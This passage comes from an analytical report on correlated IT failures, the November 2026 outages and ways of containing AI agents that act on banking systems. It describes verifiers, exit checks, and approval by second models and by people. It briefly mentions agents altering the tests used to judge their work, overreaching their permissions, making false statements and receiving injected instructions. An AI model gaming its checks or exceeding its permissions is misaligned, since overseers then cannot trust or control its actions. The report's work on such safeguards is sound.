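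The result depends on the firms competing for the same thing. Two banks don't compete for the right country code, so a more accurate shared model would mean fewer errors on average. Lending and investment are closer to the hiring model. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. With random rankings, the figure would be about 0.3%. But employers that judged applicants well would also reject the same unsuitable ones, so not all of that 20% is a harm.

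*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) is more reassuring. It calculates a limit on how much a hiring market can lose when firms follow such advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk in markets that fit its model. It leaves open the question of other models of monoculture.

### When sharing is worth the risk

Sharing a platform has practical advantages. Microsoft's single repair for EchoLeak protected every customer. If 100 companies had each built an assistant with the same flaw, 100 teams would have had to find and repair it, and some would have been slow. A large provider can also afford specialists that a small bank cannot. These advantages must be weighed against the larger failures.

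Whether clustered failures do more harm on average depends on how harm grows with the number of organisations that fail together. If ten failures on one day are exactly ten times as bad as one, clustering makes no difference to average harm, and a shared provider reduces harm if it makes each customer even slightly more reliable. If customers of a failed bank rely on being able to switch to another, simultaneous failures are worse because the other banks fail too. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of failures, so that ten together are 100 times as bad as one. In the example of 100 organisations, average daily harm is then 2 units for independent failures, 22 for r = 0.2 and 100 when everyone depends on one component. That component would have to fail about one-fiftieth as often as the separate systems to do no more harm.

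For payments, the relationship probably lies between these two cases when few banks are affected and gets steeper when many are. People can wait a day for one bank's transfers, but may be unable to pay wages or rent if most banks stop. A wrong country code that affects a few payments at each of 100 banks is less dangerous, since staff can correct the payments separately.

Besides paying for a second contract, a bank that uses two models needs software to choose between them, two sets of instructions and two sets of tests, and it must repeat the work whenever either vendor updates its model. Each addition can fail, and Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can make even hardware less reliable because it adds components. Suppose each model is unavailable on 1% of days and their outages are independent. If a payment needs both models, payments will stop on about 2% of days. If either model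 is enough, payments will stop on only one day in 10,000, provided the software that switches between them works.

A backup can also fail because everyone uses it at once. A fictional disaster described on Schneier on Security starts with a minor bug at a large provider. Agents at many companies respond by starting servers at rival cloud firms, whose agents misclassify the rush as an attack and lock new customers out. Each company's plan is sensible, but all the plans rely on the same spare capacity. No such chain of events is on record, and people could cause one without agents, though probably more slowly.

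### What financial authorities have said

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned that disruption at one of a few AI providers could become a systemic problem if firms could not switch quickly to another. It also warned that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks, and compared this with the mispricing of debt before the 2008 financial crisis. A 2024 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority found that three companies made up 44% of the model providers that firms named, and 73% of the cloud providers.

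The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national authorities, examined the issue in October 2025 and highlighted dependence on a few suppliers of chips, cloud services and models. It found that most authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring AI and lacked good data.

Regulators have done the most about platforms. In November 2025 the European Union's financial supervisors named 19 technology companies as critical to the sector, which lets the supervisors oversee them directly. The list included Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses but no company that mainly develops AI models. Britain has a similar scheme, but in January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the government had not yet named any company under it. In April 2026 the Bank of England judged that agents did not yet present a systemic risk, which may help explain the lack of urgency.

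Such rules work better for platform failures than for shared model errors. Supervisors can see an outage and ask the provider how it will restore service. A model that misreads the same addresses at 40 banks causes no outage, and each bank may record its errors as ordinary mistakes. To notice the pattern, a supervisor would need to know which model and version each bank uses for which decisions, and compare errors across banks.

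## The outages of November 2026 as a test

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, computer failures cut off email across Microsoft 365, grounded flights throughout the United States and interrupted banking at JPMorgan Chase. Apple, Marriott and the US National Security Agency (NSA) also had outages. Several experts interviewed for the Los Angeles Times article *'It's not fine'* doubted that the outages were a coincidence, and many people suspected AI. The outages can test the argument about agents and old software only where somebody has established what happened, and the Microsoft failure is the best documented.

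### How Microsoft 365 failed

Microsoft 365 includes Exchange Online for email and Teams for chats and meetings. Users connect through gateway servers, which pass each connection to the right service. The final version of Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, traces the outage to a latent Windows defect that was present on these servers but not on ordinary Windows computers.

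The defect came from a fix that Microsoft wrote for the gateway servers and installed gradually over several weeks, starting in July. The fix caused lock contention, in which many tasks wait for a shared resource that only one can use at a time. Under heavy load, this contention used up a server's processors and memory until it stopped responding. The fix had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, said in a statement reported by Business Standard that load tests had missed the defect because they concentrated on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, whereas contention was worse on machines with more.

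Three ordinary conditions then coincided:

- Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service. Lamanna first attributed this to an unrelated issue the day before. The final report attributes it to routine work while Microsoft installed a new version of the service.
- At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, a routing problem in the eastern United States made Teams connections time out. Software automatically moved Teams traffic to the gateway that Exchange Online was using, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*.
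- About 15 hours later, North American traffic reached its daily peak.

Microsoft says its service would normally have handled all three together. An example with invented numbers shows how the defect changed that. Suppose 100 servers can each handle 100 units of traffic, but the defect freezes any server that receives more than 80. Peak traffic is 6,000 units, or 60 per server. Taking 14 servers out of service raises the load to about 70 each, and adding 900 units from Teams raises it to just over 80. One server freezes, its traffic moves to the other 85, and their load rises further above the limit.

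Without the defect, the 86 servers would have plenty of spare capacity. But once 18 of them have frozen, the rest receive more than 100 units each, enough to overwhelm even a server without the defect. Repairing a few servers and returning them to service would then not help unless engineers also held back some of the traffic.

Microsoft's traffic software normally protects customers by sending them to a working server when one fails, but on 12 November it spread the overload. The main failure began at 16:20 UTC, and in less than two hours more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Lamanna gave this figure for the gateway's servers, while the final report gives it for those in North America. When capacity there ran out, the software sent traffic to other regions, which spread the failure around the world. iTnews reported that barriers between parts of the gateway should have prevented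 this but failed because of a separate problem, which Lamanna did not describe.

### Why recovery took almost a day

In its first public updates, Microsoft blamed unusually heavy traffic. By 19:20 UTC, three hours into the outage, its engineers had established that the real problem was the number of missing servers, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). A spokesperson later blamed an earlier upgrade to network capacity, as Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* reported. In its two incident reports, Microsoft has since attributed the outage to the July defect instead.

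Engineers usually undo a faulty change by going back to the previous version or turning off a feature flag, a switch that controls one piece of code. Lamanna said that neither method could quickly reverse a defect that was several months old. Going back one version removes only the latest changes, and this one dated from July. Staff at Knight Capital and RBS had made matters worse by removing the most recent change, but at Microsoft the most recent change was not the main fault.

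The engineers therefore wrote a new update that restored the old code. They had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and return it to use. They did this in large groups, sometimes with more than half of a region's servers at a time. Returning servers often froze again because so much traffic was waiting for them. Mail servers outside Microsoft added to the load by repeatedly resending undelivered messages.

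Engineers had reversed the July change on part of the system by 07:20 UTC on 13 November, and the main disruption ended at 16:10, after 23 hours and 50 minutes. Microsoft kept email in its queues for 48 hours instead of 24 and reports that it lost no business messages permanently. Some delayed messages to personal mailboxes inactive for over 30 days expired.

The people repairing the system also struggled to share information. According to internal memos obtained by Reuters and described in Mint's *What is ‘Code Red’ declared by Microsoft after historic Outlook, Teams outage*, they exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats, and the diagnostic data was scattered across several tracking systems. Microsoft now plans to use AI agents to help engineers interpret such data.

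### How a second gateway helped, and how it hurt

Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage because Microsoft runs two gateway systems. According to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Lamanna described them as "independent and heterogeneous", meaning that they run separately and are built differently. Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive can use either gateway, so they switched away from the faulty one and recovered early. Exchange Online depended on a single gateway, so its users had to wait for engineers to repair it.

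This supports the case for diversity in the previous section. If Microsoft had built the second gateway as an exact copy of the first, it would probably have had the July defect too, and moving Teams there would have offered little protection. But Teams still needed Exchange Online for calendars and to show colleagues' availability, so those functions stayed unreliable even with a different gateway.

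The second gateway also contributed to the outage. Teams had been using it until the routing problem on 12 November, when the automatic switch put Teams on the same servers as Exchange Online. A backup needs enough capacity for its existing traffic and the traffic of any service that may switch to it. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft intends to change how Teams moves between gateways and to divide the system into smaller zones that fail separately.

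### What else failed that week

The US flight stoppage began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November, when radio and radar systems became unstable at 17 of the country's 22 regional air traffic control centres. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide until 8:15 p.m. About 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely, but airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026).

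The FAA changed its explanation several times. Its latest comes from a preliminary analysis that its head, Bryan Bedford, presented to Congress on 1 December. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* gives his account. A technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, was installing a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, after an unsuccessful attempt in October. The router could not configure itself because the main fibre-optic line had a fault, which the technician did not know about. The technician forced the installation through. This flooded a backup copper line with signals, and the flood spread through the network.

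In a statement the evening before Bedford testified, L3Harris instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre. It said it had asked the manufacturer for a software change, but Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the router maker Juniper, said it had received no such request. WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026) notes that 68 routers of the same model were already working, which L3Harris did not explain. The faulty line in Bedford's account could explain why this router behaved differently.

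The two accounts agree that connecting a router to the network caused the flood. They differ mainly over whether to blame the installation or the equipment, and responsibility is still in dispute. On 2 December Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked for an independent investigation of L3Harris and an audit of the FAA's supervision. Duffy told senators that inadequate monitoring of the network had also contributed, according to Airways' *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*.

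JPMorgan Chase attributed its outage on Monday 16 November to an internal software bug. The NSA's failure the next day affected NSANet, a classified network with no connection to the public internet. The agency described the failure as a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". Apple blamed an internal update. None of these explanations identifies the specific software or change involved.

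### Three explanations

Some people attributed the outages to unrelated faults, as the organisations' own explanations suggest. A July software defect, a router in Arkansas and maintenance on an isolated intelligence network share no obvious component.

T.J. Marlin, who runs the technology company Guardrail, told the Los Angeles Times that pure coincidence was "statistically improbable" and pointed to a shared vendor, update or dependency. The probability of coincidence depends on how often such failures normally happen. If they are independent and average one a week, six or more will occur in the same week about once in 32 years. If they average two a week, that will happen about once in 14 months. Publicity also affects the count, because news organisations are more likely to report a failure at a hotel company when email and air travel have just failed.

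The second explanation is a rush to repair security flaws. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that AI finds flaws in so many systems so quickly that organisations have to patch many of them at once. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, attributed the outages to organisations patching and upgrading vulnerable old systems. Such a rush could cause outages at many organisations even if they shared no vendor. This resembles the "difficult days" in the previous section, since one source of pressure can raise many organisations' chances of failure at the same time.

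In *'A failure of implementation'*, Forlini (2026) reports that a spokesperson for Warner's office went further and linked the NSA and bank outages to faulty patching. Forlini also cites a Washington Sun report that bank chief executives and the NSA had given Congress the same explanation. Bank of America and Wells Fargo had outages that week too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the banking problems glitches associated with security updates, according to National Herald's *Race to fix AI-exposed security flaws risks more outages, warns Microsoft*.

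These statements are fairly good evidence because they agree with each other and come from people with access to the banks and the NSA. They also fit the public explanations, since a bad patch can introduce a software bug and installing a patch is maintenance. But nobody has publicly named a patch that caused any of these failures, and a bank may find it less embarrassing to say that it was hurrying to stop hackers than to say that it tested a change badly.

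The number of patches rose. Microsoft's monthly release fixed 1,235 flaws in November 2026, or 1,094 without those in its Edge browser and the Chromium software beneath it, according to Milovanovic in *Microsoft president warns more mass outages are coming*. The November 2025 release fixed 63, so the total grew at least 17-fold in a year. Most of the increase came after June 2026, when the release fixed about 200. Bank of America has assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to repair flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model. These figures show how much pressure organisations were under, but not which outages that pressure caused.

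Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested a third explanation, that code written by AI was overloading old systems, but it does not fit the two outages with detailed explanations. Microsoft found that its traffic had not risen unexpectedly, and installing a router caused the flood in the FAA's network. Duffy said that SMART, the FAA's new AI tool, had played no part. There is still some reason to consider Mullin's explanation, because companies use AI to release software faster, which may let more bugs through, as TechRadar's *'You do increase the risk of something going wrong'* (2026) points out.

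Microsoft has repeatedly said that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents caused its outage, and *Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means* (Castro, 2026) repeats this. Marcus Rogers, who directs a computer forensics laboratory at Purdue University, objected in general to companies ruling out an attack while admitting they do not know the cause. That criticism was fair for the first announcements but applies much less to Microsoft's final report, which describes a mechanism that explains the failure without an agent. Microsoft sells agents and has an interest in showing that they were not at fault, so outside confirmation would still be useful.

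Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, also said that the outage was not linked to AI. His statement counts against the possibility that AI contributed indirectly by finding the flaw that the July fix repaired. The patching explanation therefore fits the banks and the NSA better than it fits Microsoft. It doesn't fully fit the FAA either, because a failed router installation is not a security patch, though the FAA was replacing old equipment at the time.

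### The premises in the Microsoft and FAA cases

No one has shown that an agent took part in Microsoft's failure, so the case is not evidence for or against premise 1, that an agent's action on a given task is not fixed. Nobody could have predicted which server would freeze first, because that depended on the exact timing of many connections. But the defect was ordinary, and heavy load reliably triggered it. Servers that engineers had just restarted failed again when the traffic returned.

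The case gives premise 2 some indirect support because it suggests that an assumption can go unexamined for years, even in a system that its owner updates constantly. Microsoft's rerouting worked well as long as a fault was confined to one server and customers could move safely to the next. The July defect broke this assumption because the next server had the same fault and the move itself could trigger it. The faulty code was only four months old, but Lamanna told colleagues that the component had "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures", which suggests that engineers had become used to smaller problems.

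Evidence for premise 3 would be a failure caused by joining an agent to an old system. The damage at Microsoft came from the defect combined with three normal operations: maintenance, the Teams switch and the rerouting. Dulac and colleagues say Perrow's theory neglects this kind of accident. Every part was conventional software, though, so the case shows that such combinations are dangerous, but it doesn't show that agents make them more dangerous.

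The FAA case is closer to premise 3, although it also involved no agent. The router was meant to connect old parts of the network to newer digital equipment, as middleware does for a banking core. The old equipment became unstable after receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. If Bedford's finding holds, the new device, the damaged line and the old network failed together in a way the contractor had not foreseen, even though it had installed similar equipment at thousands of sites. An agent that kept retrying requests to an old system could flood it in a similar way, but so could any badly configured program.

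The outages strongly support premise 4. Microsoft 365 has more than 450 million paid commercial subscriptions, and users in at least 74 countries had problems. Staff in Britain's National Health Service went back to paper records, and a judge in Manchester sent jurors home. Even a hospital with excellent computers of its own could do nothing about a defect in Microsoft's gateway. Anderson Economic Group, a consulting firm, estimated the losses at about $7 billion, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026).

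The outage cut off agents as well as human users. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, which both offer connectors that let their models use Microsoft 365, recorded errors during the outage. If an agent sent an email again because the first copy seemed not to have arrived, Microsoft would have delivered both when it cleared the queue.

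### How faster patching strains old systems

AI can put an old system at risk without connecting to it. A model finds a flaw, programmers write a patch, and staff install it. The patched software is as deterministic as before, but the staff may have had less time to find out what else the patch changes.

Attackers are one reason for the hurry. Google warned in November that attackers now use language models to work out which flaws a software update repairs and to build attacks on those flaws. A bank that needs a month to test a patch on an old core may therefore be exposed for that month, but installing it the same day risks breaking the core.

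Testing takes longest where documentation is poor. Smith said that the danger of a faulty change grows when infrastructure is older and companies have less time to test (Silverman, 2026, *Microsoft President Warns of More Tech Outages in Coming Months*). Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that a model may find a vulnerability in seconds without identifying what else the fix will break. The person who approves the patch may not know this either. Premise 2 therefore applies to patches as well as agents, because another program may depend on the behaviour that a patch removes.

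The number of patches adds to the problem even if each one is as safe as before. Suppose every fix independently has one chance in 1,000 of causing a serious failure at a company. With 63 fixes in a month, the company has a 6% chance of at least one such failure. With 1,235, it has a 71% chance. Few companies use every product that Microsoft repairs, so the real numbers would be lower, but the risk still grows with the number of fixes. The number of possible interactions grows faster, from about 2,000 pairs with 63 fixes to about 760,000 with 1,235, too many for any company to test.

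Microsoft also wants to install urgent fixes much faster. A recent one took five to six days to reach its servers worldwide. Jason Henderson, who heads the division that runs the core Microsoft 365 services, wants fixes for the most urgent security flaws to be safely deployed everywhere within an hour of detection. CrowdStrike needed longer than that to withdraw its faulty file in 2024. An hour may be the right goal for a flaw that attackers are already using, but it would leave little time for gradual installation to reveal a mistake. The July fix went through several weeks of gradual installation and still contained a defect that appeared only in November.

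Delaying patches may be no safer than installing them. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a nonprofit, compared patching to closing a damaged bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but much better than a collapse. He expects the number of repairs to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems. If so, the strain that patching puts on old systems may be temporary, whereas an agent that writes to a banking core adds a risk for as long as it is connected.

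Organisations already keep many of the records that would show how much AI-driven patching contributed to the outages. These would be the most useful:

| Record | What would support the patching explanation |
|---|---|
| Log of changes to the failed system | Staff installed a security patch shortly before the failure |
| Report of the original flaw | An AI model found it |
| Test results and approvals | The patch had less testing than similar patches a year earlier |
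| Recovery log | Removing the patch, or correcting it, restored service |
| Failures per 100 patches, month by month | Either the rate rose, or it held steady while the number of patches grew |

The last record would also show what help a bank needs. If the failure rate per patch rose in 2026, the likely cause is haste, and more testing should reduce it. If the rate stayed the same and the number of patches grew, each patch was as risky as before, but the bank took that risk far more often. It would then need to decide which flaws are urgent enough to patch immediately.

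To show that an agent caused an outage, investigators would need records of its tool calls, the identity it used and the changes that followed in the affected system, with matching times. Such records are not public for JPMorgan Chase or the NSA, so an agent's involvement there remains possible, but nothing published so far points to it.

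## How an agent's effects can be contained

A bank can control which of an agent's results reach an account even when the agent's behaviour varies. *A Methodology for Selecting and Composing Runtime Architecture Patterns* (Srinivasan, 2026) treats the boundary between a model and the software it acts on as a contract with four parts: a proposer, a verifier, a commit step and a reject signal.

Suppose the customer whose invoice the bank paid twice complains about the $35.00 fee for the rejected rent payment, and the bank passes the complaint to an agent.

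1. The agent is the proposer. It reads the complaint, finds the fee in the account's history and proposes a refund. The proposal gives the account, the amount, the fee entry and the bank's error, with a short explanation.
2. The verifier is an ordinary program. It checks that the fee entry belongs to that account, that the refund equals the fee, that the bank has not already refunded it, and that the bank's own records contain the error.
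3. If the proposal passes, the commit step posts the refund. Only this step has credentials that can change the balance.
4. If the proposal fails, the reject signal tells the agent why. The agent may try again, say, twice before an employee takes over.

If the agent misplaced the decimal point and proposed a refund of $3,500.00, the verifier would reject it because it doesn't match the fee. This check is reliable because the core already holds an independent record of the right amount. For the earlier $15.00 payment, a verifier would have needed the invoice.

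The limit on retries matters because an agent that can't make progress may keep going. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) tested this with a small model on ten questions that required several searches. Without outside checks, the agent answered none of them and ran until it hit a limit on steps or tokens. With checks and a fixed number of retries, it answered eight and declined the other two. The test was tiny, but a stated refusal is much more useful to a bank than an agent that never finishes.

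### Fixing the exit check before the run

Mandl and colleagues offer a more general model of the same boundary. It uses these symbols:

- s⁻ is the accepted state before the run, in this case the account with the fee on it.
- B is the variation space, in which the agent may search, call tools and write drafts in any order. Nothing in B counts as authoritative yet.
- y is the result of a run, here the whole proposal with its explanation.
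- π is a projection, a function that keeps only the properties later processing uses. For the refund, π(y) could be the account, the amount, the fee entry and the bank's error.
- C is the set of exit conditions, and G is the exit check that applies them.
- s⁺ is the accepted state after the run.

Two results y and y′ are equivalent if they have the same projection:

y ≡ y′ ⟺ π(y) = π(y′)

One run may explain the refund in a sentence and another in a paragraph. If the account, amount, fee entry and error are the same, the difference has no effect on the bank's records. The exit check accepts a result if its projection satisfies the conditions (⊨ means "satisfies"):

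G(s⁻, π(y)) = accept ⟺ π(y) ⊨ C

The account moves to s⁺ if G accepts and stays at s⁻ otherwise. The bank must choose π and C before the run, and the agent must have no way to change them. Otherwise the agent could make a bad result pass by altering the test.

Choosing π is difficult because keeping too little information hides differences that matter, while keeping too much leads the bank to reject or investigate harmless variation. Old systems make the choice harder, because staff cannot write a condition about reason code 07 if no one at the bank remembers what it means. Mandl and colleagues give no general method for choosing π. Their paper is conceptual, and they have not measured whether such boundaries make a company's records more reliable.

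### Where to put the check

Engineers can check every tool call. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a system in which the model proposes each action and the surrounding program decides whether to carry it out. Anthropic's Claude Code also intercepts individual actions, according to a comparison of coding tools by Mandl and colleagues. This can stop a harmful call before it takes effect, but it causes many interruptions, and each check may cover only one step. For example, an agent might have permission to read a customer list and to send email, even though the bank forbids emailing the list to outsiders. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this problem.

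A bank can instead isolate a whole piece of work until someone reviews it. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent edits a separate branch of a program's code, has restricted network access and cannot approve its own changes. The reviewer can judge the finished work without following the steps the agent took. An agent could likewise prepare a day's refunds on a copy of the accounts. This delays the refunds, and the copy may be out of date by the time the reviewer approves the work. Isolation also works only for effects the bank can hold back, so the agent must not be able to email customers while working on the copy.

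A third option is to use the model only before any customer's case arrives. In *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote programs that then ran without it. Each program had to pass tests of security, syntax, execution and accuracy before release. On 400 tasks that involved choosing a function and its inputs, the method completed 96%. The other 16 programs ran without trouble but gave wrong answers, which the accuracy test caught. Writing the code used as many tokens as about 17 direct requests to the model, so the method soon saves tokens on a task that a bank repeats thousands of times.

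This approach is less flexible. Trooskens and colleagues also tested fixed rules on 5,680 invoices with varied layouts and poor scans, and the rules extracted only 20% of the key fields correctly. When they let the program call the model to read each field, while fixed code decided what to do next, accuracy rose to 80%, the same as for a model working alone. An error in one field out of five would still be far too many for unchecked payments.

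*Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) describes a stricter version that keeps the data itself away from the model. In a bank, this would also stop an instruction hidden in a payment's reference line from reaching the model.

### Which constraints make runs repeatable

Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, measured the effect of such constraints on two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B. One task was to calculate expected credit losses on 12 loans, four of which had deliberately invalid data. The other was to classify ten clauses of a contract. Each agent ran 100 times under three conditions:

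- With no constraints, it chose its own tools and steps.
- With fixed steps, software allowed one tool at each step, validated the output and limited retries.
- With fixed steps and a checked plan, the agent also had to submit its plan in a set format before it could call a tool.

The table shows how many runs produced a record identical to the most common one.

| Task | Model | No constraints | Fixed steps | Fixed steps and checked plan |
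|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit losses | Qwen | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contract clauses | Qwen | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Credit losses | Gemma | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contract clauses | Gemma | 56% | 38% | 100% |

Fixing the steps made the contract runs look less repeatable. Dhage traced this to the wording of the plans. If one run planned to "load_document" and another to "Load Document", their records differed even when the agents did the same things. Even without constraints, successful runs had almost identical tools, steps and outputs. With the checked plan, the software recorded a standard version instead of the model's wording, which automatically removed these differences.

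The jump to 100% therefore reflects mostly a better record, and much less an improvement in what the agents did. In the terms of Mandl and colleagues, Dhage's strict measure compared y, but a bank would usually care about π(y). The agents had already completed at least 97% of runs correctly before Dhage added the plan check.

The agent with the full set of constraints used about 16% fewer tokens than the unconstrained agent. Qwen finished 14% to 25% sooner with the constraints, but Gemma took 41% to 47% longer, probably because it had to rewrite more plans. Both tasks had four steps in a fixed order, so the results may not apply to work that branches.

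Fixing the order in which an agent calls its tools may also leave a more dangerous variation, in the values it gives them. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) ran six models on 19 tasks and found that repeated runs tended to use the same tools in the same order but with different values. On scales from 0 to 1, similarity was about 0.87 for the order and 0.69 for the values, according to Dhage's summary. An agent that always calls the right payment tool can still send the wrong amount, such as 000001500 for $1,500.00.

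### Salesforce's hybrid scripts

Salesforce has moved Agentforce, its platform for building agents, in this direction. In the earlier version, the model chose every step while running. Salesforce says that a process could pass its tests and then follow different steps in use, and that "the agent decided" is no defence in a compliance review. The new version, on general release since February 2026, lets a company write a script in which ordinary code runs the fixed steps and the model handles conversation and judgement.

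Salesforce's example is a bank transfer. The agent asks for the two accounts and the amount. Code checks that nothing is missing and that the amount is positive and within the transfer limit. Until these checks pass, the platform leaves the transfer action off the list of tools it gives the model. This is more reliable than instructing the model not to transfer money yet, because the model might not follow the instruction.

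If the condition for a transfer stays true afterwards, the model may call the action repeatedly, so the script must block it after the first transfer. Salesforce also warns against letting the model set the variable that allows the action. Code that normally runs after the model has finished does not run if the model shows certain results directly to the user, so a bank that put its last check there would miss it in those cases.

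The change is good evidence that Salesforce, a large vendor, found that letting the model choose freely was unsuitable for some business processes. But Salesforce gives no error rates from before and after the change, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### What an exit check misses

A fixed exit check is deterministic, but as Afoud and Wu point out, it passes any error that its rule does not express.

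Mandl and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that adds a check on international bank account numbers (IBANs) to a payment service. Its work must meet seven conditions, including that the existing tests still pass and that the agent has not changed the tests used to judge its work. Nobody has specified whether the service should accept an IBAN in lower-case letters, so one run could produce a program that accepts them and another could produce one that doesn't, and both would pass.

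Trooskens and colleagues provide another example, a program that decides whether a health insurer should pay for a drug. A model reads the patient's notes, and fixed code applies the insurer's rules. The code sends an impossible blood-sugar reading to a person. However, it approves the drug for anyone the model has recorded as diabetic, and nothing in the published code checks that entry against the notes, so the program would also approve the drug for a patient wrongly recorded as diabetic.

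An instruction can also be legitimate but wrong. Suppose an employee asks the agent to refund "the fee on the Harris account", but the agent finds the wrong Harris. If that customer also paid a $35.00 fee after a bank error, the refund meets every condition but goes to the wrong person. The verifier can catch this only if it has independent evidence of who complained, such as the account number from the original message.

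An agent can do harm before the exit check. If it emails the customer "we have refunded your fee" and the verifier then rejects the refund, it has made a false statement. If it puts account details into a web search, it has already disclosed them. So a check on balance changes has to be combined with limits on what the agent can read and send.

### Approval by a second model

A second model can judge things that are hard to put into a rule, such as whether the agent's explanation fits the complaint. But its verdicts may vary, for the same reasons the first model's answers do.

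In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of answers ten times each at temperature 0. Its verdict varied on ten of the pairs, and on those ten, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4.1-mini's rate of changed verdicts from 13.9% to 7.9%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 13.3% to 2.8%. These models are old, and choosing the better of two similar answers is harder than spotting a refund to the wrong account. The verdicts seem to vary mostly in close cases, which are the ones where a bank would most want a second opinion.

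*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found the same pattern on permissions in a newer model. Claude Sonnet 5 labeled tools by what they can do, so that software could block forbidden kinds of action. Over ten runs, it always gave the same labels to ten clear tools but changed its description of the action for five of ten difficult ones. In a simulation on a larger set of tools, rules based on these labels let through 14% of the tools they should have blocked.

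A check whose verdict can vary is more dangerous when an agent can resubmit. If a second model wrongly approves a bad refund 10% of the time, and its errors are independent, five attempts give the refund a 41% chance of approval. A fixed program that rejected the refund once would reject it all five times. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) studies loops in which an agent repairs its work after an unreliable check. On a deliberately hard version of a mathematics test, a rule for when to stop raised the share of valid final answers by 60.6 percentage points compared with always making five repairs.

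Mandl and colleagues leave open when a probabilistic check can reliably contain a probabilistic agent. A cautious design would let a second model block the agent's proposals but not approve one that the fixed verifier has rejected. A second model from another supplier should share fewer of the agent's errors, but it would still share some. Each extra check adds delay and the cost of another model call.

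### Approval by people

Yan also tested human approvers by having 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these extra ones. Some were arguably helpful, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed. Excluding that call, they still allowed 32%. Another group, which saw only ten of the 18 requests because a model had already approved the rest, allowed 46% of the extra actions.

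A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Members could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They approved 67% of the extra actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked about 40% of the extra actions, compared with 60% for people who reviewed each action individually.

The session took about 11 minutes and no real money was at stake, so these rates are a poor guide to how trained bank staff would behave. Tiredness is unlikely to explain the approvals in such a short session. Many people probably approved an action because it looked useful, without considering whether anyone had requested it.

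Other research suggests that fatigue makes user approval even less reliable. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command without making its effect clear. Because all the reports involve damage, they don't show how often approval prevents it.

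Fewer and clearer approval requests should help reviewers. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks dangerous actions, automatically allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) discusses approving a whole plan instead of each step, which works only if software then prevents the agent from departing from the plan. To make a refund request clearer, the reviewer's screen could show the customer's message beside the fee entry and the amount the core will post.

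A bank can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by mixing known errors into their queue. Suppose they catch 60% of these. If an agent makes 100 errors in 10,000 refunds, then at that rate the reviewers would approve about 40 of the wrong refunds.

### Limiting the damage and stopping the agent

Since some errors will pass every check, a bank also needs to limit how far they spread.

With staged release, a new version of the agent first handles perhaps 1% of complaints, then 10%, and so on. Staff need time to find errors at each stage, so improvements reach customers later. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that an update can also arrive while an agent is halfway through a task. The bank can either let the old version finish or restart the task from the last accepted state. It should not assume that the new version will reach the same result as the old one, because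 a changed model or prompt can lead to different conclusions from the same log of events. Srinivasan calls this "replay divergence".

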